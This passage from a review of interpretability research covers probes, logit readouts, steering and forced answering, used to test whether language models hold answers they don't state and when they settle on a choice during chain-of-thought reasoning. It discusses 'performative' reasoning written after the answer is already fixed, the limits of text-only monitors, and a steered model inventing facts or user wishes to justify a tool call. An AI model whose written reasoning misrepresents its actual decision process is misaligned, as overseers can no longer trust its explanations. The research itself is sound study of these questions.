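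*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) challenges even the claim about storage, reporting that most of what earlier work described as hidden knowledge is already present in the logits. In a test where models judged validity and the correct labels were certain, the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits ranked the items with a score of 0.887 to 0.980. A probe added 0.076 to the score in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.008 in one with 8 billion. The small model still answered only 50% of the items correctly, because its logits favoured one reply so strongly that the differences between items rarely changed its answer. Shifting the threshold by a constant raised its accuracy to 81%.

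When models wrote their own answers, ten surface features of the answer text matched or beat the probes on new data. The study also found that labels assigned by simple rules can create a probe signal where there was none. This objection applies more to Orgad and colleagues, who used such rules for most of their datasets, than to Gekhman and colleagues, who used a language model to judge answers and checked its decisions against human judgments. The objection about surface features applies to both.

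### Giving the model the first token

If a model has stored an answer, a small hint might be enough for it to produce the rest. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this without a probe in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, by starting the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and excluded single-token answers because the hint would have been the whole answer.

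The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. The three weakest models were at the low end, and all the other models, including the largest, had 40% to 50% of their errors corrected. A random first token made every model less accurate. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also reduced accuracy, while a generic opening phrase made no difference.

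A first token is also a hint. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct start with a wrong start for the same type of answer, such as "L" for London, that the model had considered about equally likely. They used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's own likely first tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct start changed the answer in 74% of cases and the wrong start in 78%, so a changed answer is weak evidence of what the model knows. But the model continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the other three models they tested, the figure was 60% to 65%.

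This preference is modest, but it was measured without a probe, so a probe can't have created it. It supports the claim that models store some answers they don't give. It also suggests that many of the corrections came from the information in the hint. The models could not use the preference to find answers on their own. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters without help, at least one of the resulting answers was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident when continuing its own wrong start.

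Many of these answers weren't deeply hidden either. When Llama 3.1 8B could write out its reasoning first, it found the correct answer at least once in 16 attempts for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, and for 59% of all its errors. Sampling short answers without reasoning worked much less well in the Gemma 3 models. Gekhman and colleagues also sampled short answers, so written reasoning might have uncovered some of the correct answers that never appeared in their 1,000 samples.

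### Predicting success before the answer

A probe can't be judging a supplied answer if it reads only the question. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the hidden state at the last token of a question, before the model had written anything. They averaged the states from questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference as a direction:

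w = μ(correct) − μ(wrong)

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. They fitted this direction on trivia questions and then used it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the question's text, which they turned into numbers with a separate embedding model, and asked each language model to state its confidence. The table shows the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B.

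| Test questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Internal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.708 |
| Countries of cities | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems in words | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.499 |

This model was the largest of six and gave the strongest results. In the other five, the text classifier predicted success on trivia better than the internal direction did. The direction did better on new factual subjects, where the text classifier transferred poorly.

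Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal about the model's own ability that the question's text lacks. The transfer results don't establish this. The text classifier may have learned rules that work for trivia but fail elsewhere, even though the text of the new questions still indicates how hard they are. In Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A direction that tracked only how familiar a name is would also score these answers highest.

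Performance on the direction levelled off around the middle layers, but this isn't the gradual appearance of an answer. On GSM8K, where the model has to carry out several steps of arithmetic, the direction predicted success no better than chance in Llama 3.3 70B and only slightly better in most of the other models. That is what one would expect if it reads confidence in recalling a fact. Where models replied "I don't know", their scores were usually even lower than for wrong answers, which fits the same explanation. (The researchers had counted these replies as wrong when fitting the direction, so low scores were partly to be expected.)

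*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a way to separate the model's own signal from the difficulty of the question. The method trains a probe to predict one model's success from the hidden states of another model given the same question. The second model's states can reflect that the question is about an obscure town, but not whether the first model retrieved the answer. The first model's states would therefore point to private information only if a probe trained on them predicted its success better.

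Direct comparisons with question features have found little such advantage. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less over the best baseline built from the prompt, and did 2.5 points worse on the most obscure questions. These differences were within the noise between test runs. According to the study, this is to be expected because a model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so something in its hidden states must encode refusal, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model and need not be encoded.

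*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that pass their states through the same layers several times. Hidden states alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for output probabilities and question features together. Adding the hidden states to those features raised the AUC by about 0.05. The study also compared correct and wrong responses to the same question after 48 tokens, which removes any difference in question difficulty. The probe picked the correct response in 71% of pairs, while a simple word-count classifier reading the same 48 tokens did so in 76%.

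### The path across the layers

All these probes read a single layer. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, instead used the change that each layer makes to the state at each position:

d(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ+1) − h(t, ℓ)

They gave the model a question with one candidate answer and recorded these changes for every token and layer. They joined the changes into one long sequence and trained an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in order, to predict whether the candidate was correct. They reasoned that a raw state mostly holds words and context, while the changes show how the model processes them. Simpler summaries, such as the size or curvature of the changes, had predicted correctness inconsistently.

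The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is the average accuracy on eight datasets that the classifier hadn't seen in training.

| Training dataset | Linear probe, middle layer | LSTM on raw states | LSTM on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy, easier science questions | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA, science with background facts | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

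The LSTM beat the linear probe, but raw states did better than changes in two of the three cases. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from reading the whole grid of layers and tokens with a more powerful classifier. The path through the layers also contributes something, because with only the final token's changes, the LSTM reached 73.7% after training on ARC-Challenge and 76.1% after ARC-Easy, 3 and 5 points above the linear probe.

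The classifier has 4.76 million parameters and is trained on labelled answers, so it may have learned to do part of the task itself. It also scored 96.9% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ after training on ARC-Challenge, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ. A shared pattern of correct reasoning doesn't readily explain why training on a different dataset worked so much better.

Damirchi and colleagues report that their method consistently outperforms the model's own answers. In their results, though, Llama averaged 75.7% across the nine datasets when given a few worked examples and all the options. The classifier exceeded this average with only three of its eight training datasets. The classifier always assesses a supplied answer, so the study doesn't show that the model had reached that answer by itself. The method follows the computation from layer to layer but doesn't identify any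 of its steps.

### Where a logical conclusion gets lost

Logic puzzles are a better test of computation than trivia, because the model has to derive the answer from the prompt. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models sets of rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. They measured accuracy at successive points between the hidden state and the final choice. At the last point, they summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each label's fixed string (the label plus a closing tag) and chose the string with the highest total. The table shows the results for the 9-billion-parameter model. Guessing gives 33.3%.

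| What decides the answer | Questions like the probe's training set | Deeper proofs | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe just before the answer | 97.2% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Logits for the labels at the same position | 57.3% | 48.0% | 57.4% |
| First token of the label | 57.2% | 47.8% | 56.8% |
| Whole string | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Accuracy drops when the unembedding turns the hidden state into logits, and again when the score includes tokens after the first. On the questions with new vocabulary, the whole-string score chose "unknown" 999 times out of 1,000. When a model generates an answer, the first token determines which answer it gives, so the second drop reflects the scoring method more than the model's normal behavior.

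Yan, Wang and Pan tested whether the string scores still contained information about individual questions by adding a constant to each label's score. They chose the constants so that each of the three labels would score highest about equally often on a separate set of questions, without using the correct answers. In one example whose correct answer was "true", the original scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 to "true" and 1.55 to "false" changed their scores to −2.64 and −4.63, which gave "true" the highest score.

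These constants raised accuracy on the new-vocabulary questions from 33.3% to 60.2%, correcting 371 wrong answers but making 102 correct ones wrong. On ProofWriter, which puts similar logic into ordinary sentences, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 67.8%. Setting the constants with only 25 questions worked almost as well as using 1,000. The method assumes that the true proportions of the labels are known, and in these tests they were equal.

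Two constants can't perform the deduction, and if they had only balanced the labels, accuracy would have stayed near a third. The model's own layers must therefore have produced scores that track the correct conclusion on many individual questions. Recovery was also strong on ProofWriter questions that a classifier based on word counts got wrong (64.3% with 25 questions), though the model might still have used subtler shortcuts. Of the results on trained probes and stored answers, this is the best evidence that a model computed something its chosen answer did not show. However, it doesn't show which rules the model combined to reach the conclusion.

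The string scores are part of the output, so finding this information didn't require the hidden states. The correction also recovered little that the first token had missed, raising accuracy on the new-vocabulary questions from 56.8% with the first token alone to 60.2%.

The probe's 83.0% is still well above both figures. Yan, Wang and Pan attribute the difference to distortions that vary from question to question, which two constants can't remove. But the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same kind of puzzle and may have learned to combine clues that the model never combined. Its accuracy was 14 points lower on new vocabulary than on familiar questions, which suggests it learned partly from the details of its training set. The researchers also trained control probes on random labels, and these stayed near chance. This rules out little, because random labels contain nothing that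 could help on new questions, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are a stricter check.

The correction also helped two models from other families on ProofWriter, raising OLMo-2-1B's score from 36.2% to 56.6% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 33.3% to 47.7%. But Pythia-12B's score went from 34.3% to 33.5%, which is no evidence that the model had encoded correct answers when it gave wrong ones.

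## Probing token by token through written reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Some of the intermediate work then appears as text, but the text may lag behind the hidden states. For example, a probe at token 100 might predict that the model will choose option B, even though the model doesn't write that B is the best option until token 900. The 800 tokens in between may have contributed nothing to the choice.

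The written reasoning may also have been a check, since a model with a good first guess can still use it to catch the cases where the guess is wrong. The probe may also have picked up something other than a choice, such as the name of an option the model was about to discuss. Researchers who claim that a model decided early have to rule out both possibilities.

### Predicting DeepSeek-R1's choice

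In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a chain of thought performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it weren't. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a broad exam-style test, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final choice, whether or not it was correct, using three methods: an attention probe, forced answering and a monitor given only the text.

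An attention probe reads all the hidden states that a layer has produced so far. In its simplest form, it gives the state hᵢ at each token position a weight and classifies the weighted average:

aᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

prediction = softmax(W · Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ)

Training adjusts q, which determines how much each position counts, and W, which turns the weighted average into probabilities for the four options. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on reasoning chains cut at random points so that it would work at any length.

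For forced answering, the researchers cut the chain at a given step, added an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening of an answer, and compared the model's logits for the four answer letters. The monitor, a different model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), was instructed to name the option that the text favoured or reply "N/A", without solving the question itself.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved together. The researchers summarised the difference by comparing how fast the accuracy curves rise:

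slope gap = average over positions of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

For example, let position run from 0 at the start of a chain to 1 at the end. If the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 85% to 95% and the monitor's from 45% to 95%, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, and the gap between them is 0.40.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
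|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is often performative on easy questions and genuine on hard ones. The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large in R1 but only about twofold in GPT-OSS. The measure also misses any constant lead, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would have a slope gap of zero. Part of the monitor's delay comes from the setup, because the monitor was told that "N/A" was better than guessing too early, and "N/A" never counts as a correct prediction.

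Even on GPQA-Diamond, R1 had some information about the answer at the beginning of its reasoning. At that point, at least one of the two methods, the probe or forced answering, was right on about 60% of the questions. Two independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer about 44% of the time.

Two of R1's chains show differences that the averaged curves hide. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The probe gave R1's final choice a probability above 90% at every step. Another question asked what a line of Python code would print. The probe's confidence in an answer that fits Python 2 rose to 90%, but the probe switched to a different answer when R1 noted, at step 38, that the question was about Python 3. The researchers present this as a case of genuine reasoning.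 It also shows that high confidence on the probe doesn't mean the model has settled on an answer.

They looked for such changes of mind more systematically by having the monitor mark every step where the text backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden insight. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe stayed at or above 90% throughout. These chains contained 0.020 marked steps per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the others. According to the paper's abstract, such steps occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in the probe. That is too strong, since the steady chains still had a little under half the rate of the others. The timing was also inconsistent, because reconsiderations in R1 were about twice as common after a jump in the probe as elsewhere on MMLU but not on GPQA, and the results changed with the length of the window examined.

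### What the probe adds to forced answering

For R1, forced answering gave much the same results as the probe. Where the two disagreed early in an MMLU chain, forced answering was right more often. So stopping R1 and asking for its answer was enough to discover that it could already answer before its text revealed this, without any need to read its hidden states.

The probe had a clearer advantage in smaller models. Boppana and colleagues also tested four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. In the two largest, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the chain, while the probe kept improving. The researchers suggest that the abrupt interruption puts a model in a situation it would not reach by itself. A probe does not interrupt the model, and it takes less compute because it uses states that the model computes anyway.

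Neither method shows that the model has settled on an answer. Forced answering shows what answer the model would give if its reasoning stopped at that point, but producing that answer takes some further computation. The probe only has to predict the final choice. On easy questions R1 usually chooses the correct option in the end, so the probe can predict well whenever the correct option can be read from the model's state, whether that option is a conclusion or a candidate still to be checked.

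A linear probe that read one token's state at a time averaged 31.85% accuracy across positions, close to chance, while the attention probe averaged 87.98% on the same chains. Boppana and colleagues infer that R1 doesn't keep its answer available at every token. However, they trained the linear probe with the settings that had worked best for the attention probe. The attention probe scored only about 25% when its learning rate was 100 times lower, so unsuitable settings may explain part of the linear probe's low accuracy.

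### Steering a decision to use a tool

Changing a hidden state is a more direct test than predicting from it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's decision to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. A linear probe on the state just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three.

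The researchers then built a steering direction v, the average of those states before a tool call minus their average before a reply without one, and added a multiple of it to the model's hidden states:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. The table shows how many of 100 decisions changed at the strongest setting. The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 7% to 79%.

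| Model and requests | Tool call abandoned | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model. The written reasoning often changed to fit the steered decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool could set the volume, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it wrote in its reasoning that setting the volume to 100 was the correct action. Two other language models classified the altered reasoning. They agreed on a label for 58 of the tool calls that steering added on When2Call, and they labeled 53 of those as cases where Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings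 or user wishes to support the call.

Esakkiraja and colleagues present this as causal evidence that the model encodes decisions before it starts reasoning. It shows that the direction influences the decision, but not when the model decides, because they added the vector both while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so steering also acted on the reasoning. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with reasoning than without it. Without reasoning, at most 29% of its decisions changed. If the model had already decided and the text only justified the choice, reasoning would probably have made little difference. Steering may have worked partly by altering the text, which then altered the decision.

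The early predictions may also have a simpler source. The prompt lists the available tools, and BFCL mixes requests that no tool fits with requests that one plainly fits. A classifier that read only the prompt might predict many of the decisions, and its accuracy is the baseline a probe would have to exceed. About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the probe's accuracy also dipped before returning to nearly 100%. Its prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in just over 80% of cases, so reasoning may have changed some of the other decisions.

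### When the probe reads the next word

A chain of thought usually names several candidates before it settles on one. Just before the model writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue that a probe can detect this preparation and make it look like a decision. If the next name is also the final answer, the probe can't distinguish preparation from decision, so they looked at places where the next name is a wrong candidate.

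They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B artificial puzzles called DecisionDepth, in which every candidate appears once in the prompt and in the same role. From the correctly solved puzzles, they took the state just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided that the chain hadn't yet named the right one. They then trained two small readers of the same design on these states, one to predict the candidate about to appear and one to predict the final answer. Each reader scores candidate k as

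score(k) = (Ux) · (Vaₖ),

where x is the rescaled hidden state, aₖ is the model's own vector for the candidate, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers.

The two tasks have different chance levels. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next name is never the right answer at these positions, so a reader that only learned to avoid the right answer would score 1/(K − 1). Han and colleagues subtract each chance level, averaged over the puzzles, before comparing:

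emission gap = [accuracy(next name) − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(final answer) − 1/K]

| | Next name | Chance | Final answer | Chance | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 | 0.696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.575 |

For Qwen, the calculation is 0.732 − 0.035. When the model was about to name a wrong candidate, the reader almost always identified that candidate, but it hardly did better than chance at identifying the one the model would eventually choose. This pattern also appeared before the last layer, which has to produce the next token. In Qwen, the reader could identify the next name from layer 20 of 32, while its accuracy on the final answer stayed near chance at every layer tested.

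A low score for the final answer could mean that the reader is too weak to detect it. To check, the researchers added the right candidate's vector to every state and retrained the reader. In Qwen, accuracy rose from 0.221 with nothing added to 0.249 with a thirtieth of the vector, 0.317 with a tenth and 0.975 with the full vector. The reader can therefore detect the answer in this form, even when the signal is faint. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still represent its answer in some other form.

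Han and colleagues also swapped states within a chain, replacing the layer-20 state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. The model then wrote the second name in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. But its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. In these puzzles, a state can control the next word without changing the final answer. Han and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. Their attempt to steer along the reader's own direction failed a preliminary check, changing none of 400 answers, so they draw no conclusion from it.

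The objection applies less well to easy exam questions, as their own counterexample shows. They trained attention probes on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions and tested them at points where the reasoning was about to mention an option other than the model's final choice. The probe for the option about to be mentioned beat its baseline by 0.230, and the probe for the final choice beat its baseline by 0.628. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe for the final choice predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. Its accuracy was already 0.402 above baseline before the reasoning had referred to any option by letter, when there was no earlier mention to copy.

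The final choice is an easier target for an attention probe than the next option, because it stays the same throughout a chain and the probe can accumulate evidence for it, while the next option keeps changing. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model and task by running both models on both tasks with attention probes, but the probes for the next name failed to train properly on DecisionDepth. In an exploratory run with Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the final choice was more readable than the next option. Since this model showed the opposite pattern on DecisionDepth, the choice of model alone can't explain the reversal.

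Their main result doesn't refute the finding that R1's answers are readable early on MMLU, but it does rule out treating a strong reading just before the answer is named as evidence of a decision. On DecisionDepth, the reader's accuracy for the final answer rose from 0.182 at sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named it to 0.393 at four tokens before and 0.857 at one token before. Someone who saw only the last figure might think the decision happened at that point.

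### Answers that form late

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested how much of a chain's future is readable from a single state. Their readout, Tele-Lens, passes the state h through a small trained network and then through the model's own unembedding matrix:

Tele-Lens = softmax(W_U · B · GeLU(A · h))

A and B are learned matrices, and GeLU is a smooth function that makes the readout non-linear. The researchers applied this readout to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained specifically on their 12 tasks.

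In one task, Parity, the models must determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. They solve it by counting through the list in writing. The table shows the probability that the readout assigned to the final answer as the smaller model finished its count; guessing would give 0.50.

| Position in the chain | Probability of the final answer |
|---|---|
| Three digits still to count | 0.49 |
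| Two digits still to count | 0.51 |
| One digit still to count | 0.51 |
| Last digit counted | 0.97 |

The readout didn't predict the result, even with one digit left. Qwen3-32B followed the same pattern. But on MMLU and CSQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the answer was partly readable within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this early signal a "gist". On almost every task, the early readout was less accurate than the same model answering without reasoning, so they argue that it doesn't reflect a finished plan. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Parity result, because an imperfect readout would also score lower.

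Other predictions from single states were also short-range. In the specially trained model, the readout's top five guesses included the true token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often further ahead. Chain length was predictable on Parity, but mainly because longer lists need longer counts. The early states predicted length poorly on a task where it depended on a path the model had not yet traced.

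A decision about whether to act can also form late. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow conversations among several people and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the conversation's text. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC reached 0.976. By then the hidden state also reflects the reasoning the model has just written, so Mendi and Bent caution that a late probe may only recover what is written there.

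So they also changed the reasoning. Cutting it short altered many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length altered even more. Much of the effect of cutting therefore came from breaking the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning still moved decisions back towards the original ones, more than filler did, so its content had a modest influence.

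Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows how strongly format can affect experiments of this kind. Garcia gave models finished solutions to school maths problems and varied both the reasoning and the last line, which states the answer. These are the shares of correct answers from Qwen 2.5-3B:

| | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

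The last line mattered far more than the steps above it. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered the model's accuracy by 76 points, but by only 4 after Garcia removed the sentence that gives the answer. Damaging a chain to find its important steps may therefore reveal only where the answer appears. Forced answering has the same weakness once an answer appears in the text, because the model may repeat it. Larger models seem less prone to this problem, since Qwen 2.5-32B still answered 94% of problems correctly when the last line was wrong.

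Garcia also tested models while they were still writing their reasoning, and reports that the models had settled on the final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. The earlier findings therefore don't mean that a model ignores its reasoning while writing it.

### Difficulty, format or probe?

The table sets the main results side by side. "One state" means that the probe read a single token position at a time.

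| Task | Model | Probe reads | Final choice early in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | DeepSeek-R1 | all states so far | clearly readable |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | all states so far | partly readable, then rises gradually |
| MMLU | Qwen3-8B | all states so far | clearly readable |
| MMLU, everyday knowledge | Qwen3-32B | one state | partly readable |
| Whether to call a tool | Qwen3-4B, GLM-Z1-9B | one state | clearly readable |
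| Whether to speak | Qwen3-8B | one state | barely better than the text alone |
| DecisionDepth | Qwen3.5-4B | one state | at chance |
| Parity | Qwen3-32B | one state | at chance until the count is nearly complete |

Difficulty for the model in a single pass explains more of this than anything else. Counting digits is easy for a child, but the models answered Parity almost at random when they couldn't write out the count, while a question about an obscure historical term may need only recall. Boppana and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues, each compared tasks while keeping the model and the kind of probe fixed. In both studies, the answer appeared early when recall was enough and late when the model had to combine several steps. Model size has a matching effect. On MMLU, the final choice was more readable at the start of the chain in larger models, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter model the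 probe's accuracy was near chance until the second half.

Mendi and Bent's experiment comes closest to changing the difficulty directly. Without reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B spoke up in 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so it had no useful decision to encode in advance. Mendi and Bent then trained a version to decide without reasoning, and a probe could read that version's decision at the end of the prompt with an AUC of 0.997. With the same conversations and underlying model, the decision appeared early once the model could make it in one pass.

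Answer format explains less of the difference between the DecisionDepth and MMLU results. DecisionDepth uses names as answers, while MMLU uses letters. If a chain rarely writes a letter before its conclusion, a probe has fewer upcoming mentions to confuse with the answer. But a probe can't always read a letter answer early. When Han and colleagues tried to reproduce the early MMLU result in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, their probe's accuracy was only 0.294 a quarter of the way through the chain, compared with 0.267 for always naming the most common letter.

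That failure probably has more to do with the probe, which used only the last 64 tokens. On the same model and test, Boppana and colleagues' attention probe, which used all the tokens so far, averaged 64% over the whole chain. The figures cover different positions, so they aren't directly comparable. But together with R1's 32% for a linear probe and 88% for an attention probe, they suggest that a weak probe can miss an answer that is present early. Results in which the answer appears late are therefore less secure than they look if they depend on single-state probes. Parity is an exception, because the same readout worked well there as soon as the count was complete.

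Probe type can't explain all the differences either, because R1's results differed between MMLU and GPQA even with the same probe. The researchers trained the probe on MMLU and applied it to GPQA unchanged, which may have lowered its accuracy on GPQA, but forced answering, which requires no training, showed the same contrast. Nobody has yet varied task, format and probe independently in one experiment.

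### Stopping early

If a probe can read the answer before the chain ends, a system could stop there and save the remaining tokens. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 when the probe's confidence passed a threshold and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, a threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved 50% and also kept 97%. These figures come from the body of the paper, while its abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA.

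The GPQA saving is hard to reconcile with a clean division between performative and genuine reasoning. If R1 can skip half its tokens there with little loss of accuracy, much of what it writes on hard questions also comes after the answer has become readable. The 3% loss suggests that the later tokens sometimes corrected a confident early reading, as they did in the Python example.

Xu and colleagues tried to skip the reasoning altogether. After the first five tokens, they measured how undecided Tele-Lens was among the 20 possible answer tokens:

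uncertainty = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 20

The value is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all 20 are equally likely. If it fell below 0.1 at any of the five tokens, the model answered immediately. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of the everyday-knowledge questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity lists, and its average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. The method kept the reasoning where the model needed it, but across all 12 tasks the model skipped reasoning on just 2.8% of questions, so the total saving was small.

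Both methods need a fixed list of possible answers, such as the four letters of a multiple-choice question, so they would not work in this form for an essay or a computer program.

### Following a whole chain

Probe readings can change within a few words. In Han and colleagues' puzzles, probe accuracy for the final answer rose to 0.857 just before the model named it in its conclusion, then fell back to 0.389 two tokens later. It fell because the model had written the name and no longer needed to prepare it, not because the model had abandoned its answer. A single reading could suggest a firm decision or none at all, so it takes a series to show this pattern.

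Xu and colleagues used such series to predict whether a chain's final answer would be correct. For their specially trained model, they averaged Tele-Lens's uncertainty about the final answer over the five positions where it was lowest. This predicted correctness with an average AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best measure based on the output probabilities of the whole chain. But much of the benefit of choosing a few positions doesn't depend on hidden states. In Qwen3-32B, whose chains averaged more than 7,000 tokens, using only the 100 least probable tokens raised the AUC of an ordinary output-based measure from 0.72 to 0.78.

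Afzal and colleagues (2025) reported that, before a chain of reasoning is complete, hidden states already contain information about whether it will succeed. According to Esakkiraja and colleagues, Anqi Zhang and colleagues (2025) could tell whether an answer was correct early enough to stop the reasoning. As with short answers, such probes may partly detect that a question is easy.

How the probe's reading changes from step to step may also be a signal. On the Python question, the option that R1's probe rated most likely changed at about the same time as the text changed direction. Boppana and colleagues' results on timing were inconsistent, so the two don't reliably change together. In GPT-OSS, the text tended to change direction before the probe's reading jumped, which would fit reasoning that changes the model's belief instead of reporting it, but that pattern also depended on the analysis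 settings.

A chain can also go wrong after the model has passed through a useful state. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), cited by Han and colleagues, found that the solution can still be recovered from the hidden states when the written reasoning fails. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which patched states from written chains into runs without reasoning, had more success with states from early in the chain. One possible reason is that the model sometimes starts with a good guess and then abandons it as the reasoning continues. In that case the written reasoning would affect the answer by making it worse, and stopping early would help. But choosing the right state to recover requires a way to recognise it without knowing the answer, and finding a successful patch by trying many positions doesn't provide one.

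## Comparing layer-by-layer processing with human response data

Researchers can compare a model's hidden states with its written chain of thought, but the same model produces both. Human behaviour offers an independent comparison. Two people asked for the capital of Illinois may both answer "Springfield", but one types it immediately while the other first types "Chi" and deletes it. Psychologists treat such corrections, along with slow responses and indirect mouse movements, as signs that a wrong answer competed with the right one. If a readout of the middle layers shows wrong answers such as Chicago ahead on the questions that make people hesitate, the pattern is less likely to be noise, because nobody fitted the readout to human data.

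### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Hu and colleagues, who collected the capitals with a more populous rival, made this comparison for 18 language models and two image classifiers. They used six kinds of task:

| Task | Example | Tempting wrong answer | Human data besides accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | type the capital of Illinois | Chicago | response time and typing, 56 people |
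| Recognising capitals | choose Springfield or Chicago | Chicago | response time, 41 people |
| Animal categories | is a whale a mammal or a fish? | fish | response time and mouse paths, 108 people |
| Gender | is a worker who is somebody's grandmother a man or a woman? | the gender people associate with the job | none |
| Syllogisms | does this conclusion follow? | the verdict that fits prior beliefs | response time |
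| Distorted images | name the object | none | response time |

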